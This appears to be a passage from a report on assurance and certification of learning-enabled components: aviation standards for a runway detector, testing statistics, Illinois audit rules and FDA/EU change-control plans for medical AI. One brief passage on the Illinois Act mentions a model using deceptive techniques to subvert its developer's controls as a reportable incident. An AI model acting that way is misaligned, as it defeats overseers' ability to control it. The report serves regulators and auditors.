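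*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) adds that a record becomes evidence only together with a statement of fact that someone can verify. For example, a folder of photographs can become evidence once the developer states that the system found the runway in all of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, limits the main claim to a defined scope, so a case for running a train on dry rails doesn't cover running it in the rain.

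### A short case for a runway detector

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a machine-learning system from the company Daedalean that helps pilots of small aircraft land in daylight and clear weather. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-looking camera, and conventional software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct path. The pilot sees the result on a display.

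Consider an invented example in which a company wants approval for a similar detector at every hard-surface runway in one country. It trained the network on images from 40 airports, then flew 3,000 approaches at ten others without a failure. All 50 airports were busy, chosen because they offer plenty of landings to film. The network may have learned to identify runways by the black rubber that landing aircraft leave on them. If so, it could fail at quiet airfields, where there is little rubber, or on newly resurfaced runways, where there is none.

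The main claim is that in daylight and clear weather, the detector guides the pilot safely to any hard-surface runway in the country. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works at the ten test airports | 3,000 approaches without a failure | Later approaches there resemble the tested ones |
| The version on the aircraft matches the trained network | Outputs of both on the same images | The images cover the range of normal inputs |
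| The detector works at other airports | The network never trained on the ten test airports | Other airports have the features it relies on |
| Pilots notice wrong guidance in time | Simulator sessions with deliberate faults | Pilots are as attentive on real flights |

Test results are enough for the first two claims, as long as their assumptions hold. The last claim depends on pilots, and explaining the network would add little to it. But the claim about other airports depends on an assumption about the mechanism, namely which features the detector relies on. The case contains no evidence for this assumption, and testing another thousand approaches at busy airports would not provide any.

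The company could edit the rubber out of the test images and see whether the detector still finds the runway. This takes little work and would settle the question about rubber, but it works only for features that someone has thought of. The 50 airports may share others, such as a parallel taxiway or closely mown grass. The training records would help an auditor list what the airports had in common. Alternatively, studying the network's internals might show that its output comes almost entirely from the runway's long edges and painted stripes. Such an explanation wouldn't replace the tests, but it would make the results from the ten test airports good evidence about every runway with clear edges and stripes.

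### DO-178C and the reason for every line

Conventional aircraft software has a different safeguard against unexpected behaviour. US and European regulators accept the standard DO-178C (published in Europe as ED-12C). A developer who follows it works from the system's requirements to more detailed ones and then to source code, and records every link. For example, the records might link a requirement that the display go blank within a second of a camera fault to a detailed requirement to check the camera ten times a second, to the lines of code that do so, and to the tests of those lines.

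Reviewers follow the links in both directions to find missing functions, which are requirements with no code, and lines of code with no requirement. The developer has to find the reason for each such line or remove it. The developer also measures which parts of the code run during tests based on the requirements, because code that never runs in these tests may be code that nobody asked for. The standard has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for software that does not affect safety. At level C the tests have to run every statement at least once, and levels B and A add stricter rules about the program's branches.

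Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither check works for a neural network. People cannot interpret individual parameters, so they cannot link a requirement to one. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single photograph can achieve 100% coverage. Nobody can write requirements that define which patterns of pixels count as a runway, which is largely why the company used a neural network. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, also identifies the lack of a specification as one of the main obstacles to assurance.

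The program that runs the network can still pass both checks because it meets its requirements, which are to multiply and add certain numbers. It would also pass if those numbers were random.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's answer is to examine how the network learned. Its guidance of March 2024 calls this learning assurance, which means planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. In outline, the developer does the following:

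1. Describe the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the light, the weather and the types of runway.
2. Collect and label data, divide them into sets for training, validation and testing, and check that they represent those conditions.
3. Train the network, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new data than on the data it has seen.
4. Convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft, and show that the conversion did not degrade it.
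5. Test this version on independent data and then as part of the whole system.

Checking the data could reveal the problem with the rubber, but only if the description of the conditions includes quiet or newly resurfaced runways. If nobody thought to list them, the data could appear complete without them.

EASA also requires the developer to identify who needs explanations apart from the users, such as engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, and to document the methods that will provide them. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how outputs depend on inputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. One suggested method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. A map that highlighted the rubber would be a valuable warning. However, EASA does not specify how accurate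 or complete an explanation has to be, and it acknowledges that its process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

Other objectives address what remains unexplained by requiring the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the described conditions, indicate the level of confidence in its output, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures when a model's logic cannot be fully understood.

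EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". This is literally false, as the two classifiers with identical parameters showed, but it is sensible advice for a regulator who cannot read the parameters.

EASA initially accepts learned components only at level C or below, or level D or below if they learned from unlabelled data. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The agency had proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act.

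### The unfinished joint standard

Aircraft makers would rather satisfy one standard than two. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has worked on a shared standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee's slides, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), listed June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot alone had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

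The draft adds a layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Developers define a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the processing of their data. They then write requirements for it, manage its data, design and train the model, and verify each product of this work. They also check that the planned implementation will preserve the model's performance before handing the model to software engineers, who still follow DO-178C.

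The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process rather than the finished model. The FAA instead wants evidence about six characteristics of the model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. None of the six requires explaining why the model behaves as it does.

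The FAA has already agreed on such evidence for one simple function. Collins Aerospace uses a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation.

### AMLAS and ISO/IEC TR 5469

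The joint committee also drew on AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021 for building an assurance case alongside a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage provides a template for part of the argument and lists the evidence to include.

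For the runway detector, the data stage of AMLAS would require the company to justify its data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the training stage, the company would log its design decisions and the reasons for them, such as why its engineers chose a certain type of network. These reasons do not explain what the network learned. In the verification stage, the company would test the model on data that the developers did not use to build it, and could add mathematical proofs about its behaviour. Writing out the argument, as AMLAS requires, would make the gap in the case for other airports easier to notice.

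ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) applies to safety-related AI in any industry and divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for Class I. They are inadequate for Class II, but developers can identify other methods to make up the difference. Nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. The runway detector would probably belong to Class II, at least as an aid to a pilot who can see the runway. The report treats a lack of transparency as one risk factor among several, and describes designs in which conventional software supervises the AI. As a technical report, it cannot set requirements, but its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, would.

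The documents differ in the evidence they ask for:

| Document | Process | Behaviour | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Yes | Tests against requirements | A requirement behind every line of code |
| EASA guidance | Yes, especially data and training | Performance, robustness and monitoring in use | Explanation methods, with no set standard |
| Draft ED-324 | Yes, its main emphasis | Tests against performance requirements | No separate process for this |
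| AMLAS | Yes, with reasons for design decisions | Tests, and proofs where possible | Not required |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | Tests and supervision | Transparency as a risk factor |

Evidence about the process can establish that all 40 training airports were busy, but not that this led the network to rely on rubber.

### How far testing can go

Some engineers think that enough testing and control of the development process make explanation unnecessary. SAE and EUROCAE come close to this position in slides that describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, the regulator sets a maximum failure rate for the detector, and the company shows that the actual rate is lower. A monitor switches the detector off when conditions differ from those in the tests. Nobody has to interpret the network, so there is no risk of relying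 on a plausible but wrong interpretation.

How much testing this takes is a matter of arithmetic. If the detector fails on a proportion $p$ of approaches, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the company needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

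The last step works because $\ln 20$ is almost 3 and $-\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. The 3,000 approaches therefore support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If one trial had failed, the company would have needed about 4,700 for the same conclusion. If it retrained the network to correct the fault, it would have to start counting again, because retraining can change every parameter.

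Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 approaches. Twenty aircraft each flying ten a day would need about four years, which is expensive but possible. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators expect a rate of around one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to complete the three billion hours needed to demonstrate that rate.

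The main objection to relying on tests is that, as Adelard writes, the opacity of AI systems and their lack of specifications limit what testing can achieve in practice. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes to an input can cause chaotic changes in a model's output, so good performance on one image is weak evidence about a slightly different one. They regard explanations as one way to control such risks and as an aid to diagnosing failures.

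Nobody tests conventional software for three billion hours either, but regulators do not accept it on tests alone. They also rely on people having reviewed the reason for each part of it. A learned network lacks this support, so the argument for accepting it must rely more on tests. It is therefore reasonable for the first rules for learned components to exclude levels A and B.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and a company can easily count too many. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300,000 in under three hours, but successive pictures are nearly identical. The 3,000 approaches took place at only ten airports, and if the detector depends on rubber, all the approaches to one runway will tend to succeed or fail together. The company has only ten trials for its claim about other airports. With ten successes, it can be 95% confident only that the detector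 works at roughly three quarters of airports or more, even if it chose the ten at random.

The company could therefore test the detector at 59 of the country's airports, chosen at random. If it worked at all of them, the company could be 95% confident that it works at more than 95% of the country's airports, without knowing anything about the mechanism. This would be much better evidence than more approaches to the same ten runways. The detector could still fail at almost one airport in 20, and the result would no longer apply if many runways were resurfaced.

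How much evidence a runway detector needs depends on what happens when it fails. If a pilot can see the runway in clear weather, random testing and a reliable monitor are probably enough without an explanation of the network's mechanism. They would not be enough if the detector landed an airliner by itself, but current explanations could not provide the missing assurance either. An auditor who is 95% sure that the network relies only on edges and stripes still has 5% doubt, which is far more than one in a billion.

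A second system can reduce the need for both. Suppose the detector gives wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, and a check against satellite positioning fails on one in 1,000. Together they would let through one error in a million approaches, provided the check is no more likely to fail when the detector does. That is plausible for satellite positioning, because it does not depend on how the runway looks, but much less plausible for a second network trained on pictures of the same 50 airports. To judge whether two safeguards are likely to fail together, an auditor has to know something about what causes each to fail.

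Agogino and colleagues do not specify how much evidence is sufficient for a component of a given importance. Both sides of this dispute could agree on every test result for the runway detector and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

### What Illinois asks its auditors to examine

Illinois will require yearly audits of some developers of the largest AI models from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that newly meets both thresholds has 90 days before the duty applies.

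The auditor needs people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor is therefore in a stronger position than METR and Redwood were at OpenAI. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

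The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits required by the Illinois Act as "examining model risks and mitigations". The Act's text is narrower and limits the audit to compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The audit report must describe any material departures from that section, assess the developer's internal controls, and set out the audit's methods. It must also include an "explanation" of why the developer departed from the law's requirements, rather than of why a model behaved as it did.

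Similarly, the incident-reporting rules require the developer to report the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies as critical within 72 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has probably occurred. The developer does not have to report the cause. It may still need to form a view about the cause, because one kind of critical incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls. Telling deception from an ordinary malfunction may require looking at the model's reasoning or internals.

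An audit could also cover causes indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer responds to critical incidents, and the developer must follow that description. If the developer commits to tracing each incident to its origin in training, the auditor has to check whether it did. But if the developer commits only to withdrawing the model and notifying customers, the auditor can find it fully compliant even if nobody asked why the model failed.

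## Approving systems that keep changing

The aviation standards now being drafted mostly cover networks that stop learning before use. Makers of medical AI, however, want to keep improving their products after approval, and hospitals may need these updates because patients, scanners and treatments change. But the tests and explanations behind an approval describe the system as it was when tested, so an auditor has to work out how much of that evidence still applies to the system now in use.

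### What can change after approval

The simplest kind of adaptive system is a fixed model that its maker replaces from time to time. The pneumonia classifier's maker might retrain it every three months and send the new version to every hospital. Evidence about the old version still applies to that version, which matters if a patient complains about a diagnosis it made. For the new version, the old explanation is only a hypothesis. If the maker fine-tuned the old version, an auditor can repeat the earlier patching test on the same neurons. If it trained a new network from different random starting values, different neurons may detect the hospital label, or the network may use another mechanism.

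Other systems learn while in use. A classifier could adjust its parameters each time a doctor confirms or corrects a diagnosis, and 40 hospitals would soon have 40 different classifiers that nobody had tested. Approval can then cover only the learning rule and the limits on what learning may change. Tight limits make such a system practical to test. Suppose learning can change only the threshold score above which the classifier outputs "pneumonia", and only between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of cases caught or the number of false alarms, so tests at 0.4 and 0.6 give the highest and lowest values of both counts for every setting in between.

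There is no such shortcut for a system that can change millions of parameters. Adelard writes that assurance would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, and that this is probably infeasible in most cases. A system that keeps learning can also reinforce its own mistakes. If doctors defer to a diagnostic classifier, for example, some of the diagnoses it learns from will be its own. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit such feedback loops.

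A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. Ana's lender could use one language model all year and refuse different people in the autumn because someone had edited the lending policy that the software adds to the input. A memory of earlier conversations or a hospital's new X-ray machine can have a similar effect. In each case, the hash of the model file would stay the same. An explanation of the mechanism stays correct for the inputs used to test it, but predictions of overall performance may fail because the system's inputs no longer resemble those in the tests. Approval has to cover the system's documents and memory as well as its model. For example, the company could use a dated copy of a database and retest the system before replacing the copy.

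### The FDA's change control plans

A regulator could require a new application for every significant change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that under European rules, the paperwork and expense often lead manufacturers to stop changing a model once it is on the market. The main alternative is to approve a plan of future changes together with the first version.

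The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had explicit legal power to do this since December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance, a reissue of a text from December 2024. A plan has three parts, which the 2024 text describes in detail:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test, and they have to stay within the device's intended use.
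2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to if the company makes them all.

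If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make these changes without applying again. If an update fails its evaluation, the company does not release it and records the failure.

The guidance uses invented cases to show the limits of what a plan permits. In one, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, in order to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can predict instability before it begins, but the company cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another case, a company makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to determine the correct answers using a different method from the one in its protocol. This also requires a new application, even though the FDA had approved the change itself.

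The guidance is not binding, but the underlying law is. According to the FDA, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act handles the same problem by defining which changes require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. Article 43(4) requires one after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after a system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation.

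A company that plans to retrain its classifier every quarter could therefore cite that plan as a reason not to count the updates as substantial. Even an unplanned update might not count as substantial if it didn't affect compliance, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU AI Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider who wrote only "we will retrain on new data to improve accuracy" could claim to have planned almost any update, whereas the FDA would probably reject such a plan as too vague. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* also criticises the definition of substantial modification as vague. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the term, and the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in June 2026,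 according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

Medical devices may come under somewhat different rules. Freyer and colleagues explain that the July 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law provides equivalent protection, and requires it to adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The Commission has separately proposed adding change control plans to device law. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome this but think it helps only with changes a company can anticipate. It would not cover a diagnostic model that learns continuously, or an agent that queries a database such as PubMed, a constantly updated index of medical research.

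### An update that passes on average

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's maker gets approval to retrain it every quarter. The fixed test set contains 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 1,000 without. Of those with pneumonia, 900 had their X-rays taken on a fixed scanner and 100 on a portable one. The plan has two rules:

- Each update must catch at least 88% of the pneumonia cases in the test set, and raise false alarms for at most 12% of the healthy patients.
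- If the classifier catches fewer than 85% of confirmed cases across all hospitals in any month, the company restores the previous version.

With invented figures, the first year goes like this:

| Version | Cases caught, fixed scanner (of 900) | Cases caught, portable scanner (of 100) | All cases caught (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (approved) | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| April | 817 | 89 | 906 |
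| July | 832 | 70 | 902 |
| October | 838 | 69 | 907 |

False alarms stay at about 10%, so every update passes. The July version catches slightly more cases overall than the approved one. But of the 100 patients who were too ill to stand and so had portable scans, it misses 30, while the approved version missed 10.

The rollback rule doesn't help either. If one pneumonia patient in ten has a portable scan, the classifier still catches about 90% of cases overall. In November an intensive-care unit, where every scan is portable, complains that the classifier is missing pneumonia. Rolling back would restore the July version, which has the same fault.

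An auditor could find the cause in four steps:

1. Look up in the log which version examined each missed patient. Hospitals may install updates on different days, so the date alone is not enough.
2. Run all four versions on the same portable scans. The number of cases caught drops between April and July. With 40 versions, repeated halving would find the change in about six comparisons, if the fault persisted once it had appeared.
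3. Compare the provenance records for April and July. Suppose they show two changes: 3,000 new training scans, and new code that crops the edges of each image.
4. Retrain the April version with each change separately, using several random seeds. If it catches about 88 of the 100 cases with only the new scans and about 71 with only the cropping, the cropping is responsible.

Portable X-rays are often badly centred, so the new code may be cutting off part of the lungs. The auditor can check this by comparing the images before and after cropping.

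This works only if the company has kept the parameters, image-processing code and threshold of every version, along with its training data, settings and seeds. The test results have to be available for each patient, with the type of scanner. If the company had kept only the totals (900, 906, 902 and 907), its records would show that the classifier never fell below its approved performance. The hospital's log has to identify the version behind each diagnosis and preserve the original scan, because a cropped image would not show what the cropping had removed.

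A better plan would also have set a pass mark for portable scans, and the FDA asks companies in its guidance which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate. But such pass marks also produce false alarms. Suppose the plan required an update to catch at least 85 of the 100 cases with portable scans. A version that catches 90% of such cases in the long run would still fail about 4% of the time by chance. If the plan applied the same test to 20 independent groups of that size, at least one would fail by chance in more than half of all updates. The company can reduce this problem by testing larger groups, or by setting separate pass marks only for the groups where a missed case does most harm.

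### Configuration control and field feedback

Configuration control is the engineering practice of identifying and controlling every version of every part of a system. Adelard recommends applying it to anything that may affect an AI system's behaviour, including the training and test data, the training process and the finished model. It says this need not differ much from configuration control for ordinary software. Predicting the effect of a change is much harder, because even reordering the training data can produce a significantly different model.

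Adelard expects almost any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation of the model. A change elsewhere in the plant may also require it, if the old test data no longer represent the conditions. Adelard warns that keeping the justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that will need very few updates. The FDA is less strict and lets a company justify using only part of the original testing for an update. Adelard's report isn't a statement of the nuclear regulator's policy.

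UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, puts more weight on what happens after release. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its assurance case and monitors them in use. For a car, one indicator might be how often it passes too close to a pedestrian. If the rate exceeds the limit, a claim or assumption in the case was wrong, even if nobody was hurt. The developer then has to investigate and correct the case or the car.

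The same idea would have exposed the July update much sooner. Suppose that 40% of the intensive-care patients have pneumonia. The April version would output "pneumonia" for about 42% of them, counting false alarms, and the July version for about 34%. The company would have reason to suspect a problem after a few hundred scans, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. But pneumonia is less common in summer, so the season could also explain the drop. To find out, the company could run the April version in the background on the same scans. Any difference between the two versions' outputs would come from the update, not the season.

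### How companies use approved plans

Change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. In November 2024, according to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said that the agency had authorised plans but no adaptive AI devices. Until then, at least, companies had used the plans to replace one fixed model with another, not to let models learn in use.

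Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the device's maker, describe one such replacement in detail in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The device, Fibresolve, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another network that also uses the patient's age, sex and result on a breathing test, and it reverts to the first version if any of these is missing.

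The company ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original approval. Among the 83 patients with the disease, the old version caught 34 and the new one caught 37. Among the other 217, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and these totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be luck. But the plan only required evidence that neither the share of cases caught nor the share of healthy patients correctly cleared had fallen by 10 percentage points or more, and the new version passed both tests easily.

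That is a fairly generous margin for a device that originally caught 41% of cases. The subgroups were also too small to rule out a fault like the one in the July update, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the subgroup results as exploratory. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions caught only 11.8% of cases.

### Many small changes

A series of changes permitted under an approved plan may add up to a system that no regulator would have approved. If each version could be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, a classifier that began by catching 90% of cases could be catching only 74% after eight quarterly updates. Comparing each update with the original as well as with the previous version, as the FDA recommends, prevents this. US law has a similar rule for the many devices that reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If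 the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

But these comparisons limit changes only in what the company measures. Ten more Fibresolve updates, each changing the output for ten patients, could alter the result for up to 100 of the 300 while leaving both totals the same. The FDA considers the cumulative effect when it approves the plan, before the company makes the changes, and does not intend to review updates made under the plan again.

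A simple limit on how far any version may differ from the original would block real improvements. The first version of Fibresolve was wrong about 78 of the 300 patients, so a perfect successor would have to disagree with it on all 78. A regulator would do better to limit the number of patients whom the original classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. For the second version of Fibresolve, that number was two.

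### Worn-out test sets

A test set becomes less informative each time a company uses it to choose between models. Suppose the company trains 20 candidate updates, none of which is really better than the approved classifier. Each gives a different output for 100 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients in the test set, and each of these changes is as likely to be a correction as a new mistake. Chance alone will typically raise or lower the number of cases a candidate catches by about 10. If the candidates vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average appear to catch about 19 more cases than the approved version. If the company releases that candidate, it will report an improvement of almost 2 percentage points that is due only to chance.

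Developers can prevent this by keeping the test set out of the selection process and using it only on the finished update. Even then, they learn a little from each result. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will stop such knowledge from biasing later versions. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the 300 patients falls short of a new, independent validation, but argue that a new clinical study for every revision would be far less efficient. Their argument is reasonable for one update but becomes weaker with each further one.

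An independent body could hold the test set and tell the company only whether an update had passed. It could also replace part of the set each year to keep it representative as patients and scanners change. Scores from different years would then be hard to compare, but the original version could be run on the new set as well, provided the company has kept a copy.

### Passing without an explanation

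A behavioural test can show that an update meets the pass mark without showing why. The second version of Fibresolve may do better because of the breathing test, the patient's age or how the new network analyses scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that separating the contributions of the three added variables would require building models outside the plan's scope. If a later version performs badly at a hospital that measures breathing differently, nobody will know how much the device depends on that measurement.

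Defenders of the plans can fairly reply that good test results are probably enough because a doctor also reads the scan, just as they were enough for the runway detector when the pilot could see the runway. The FDA's plans also require some attention to causes. A company must give a reason for each change and link the change to the methods used to make and test it. It may retest a failed update only if it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. But updates that pass, such as the July version of the pneumonia classifier, need no such analysis.

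Companies could make causes easier to find by changing one thing at a time. If the maker of the pneumonia classifier had added the new scans in July and the cropping in October, an auditor could have identified the cropping as the likely cause by running the saved versions, without retraining anything. However, improvements would reach patients more slowly.
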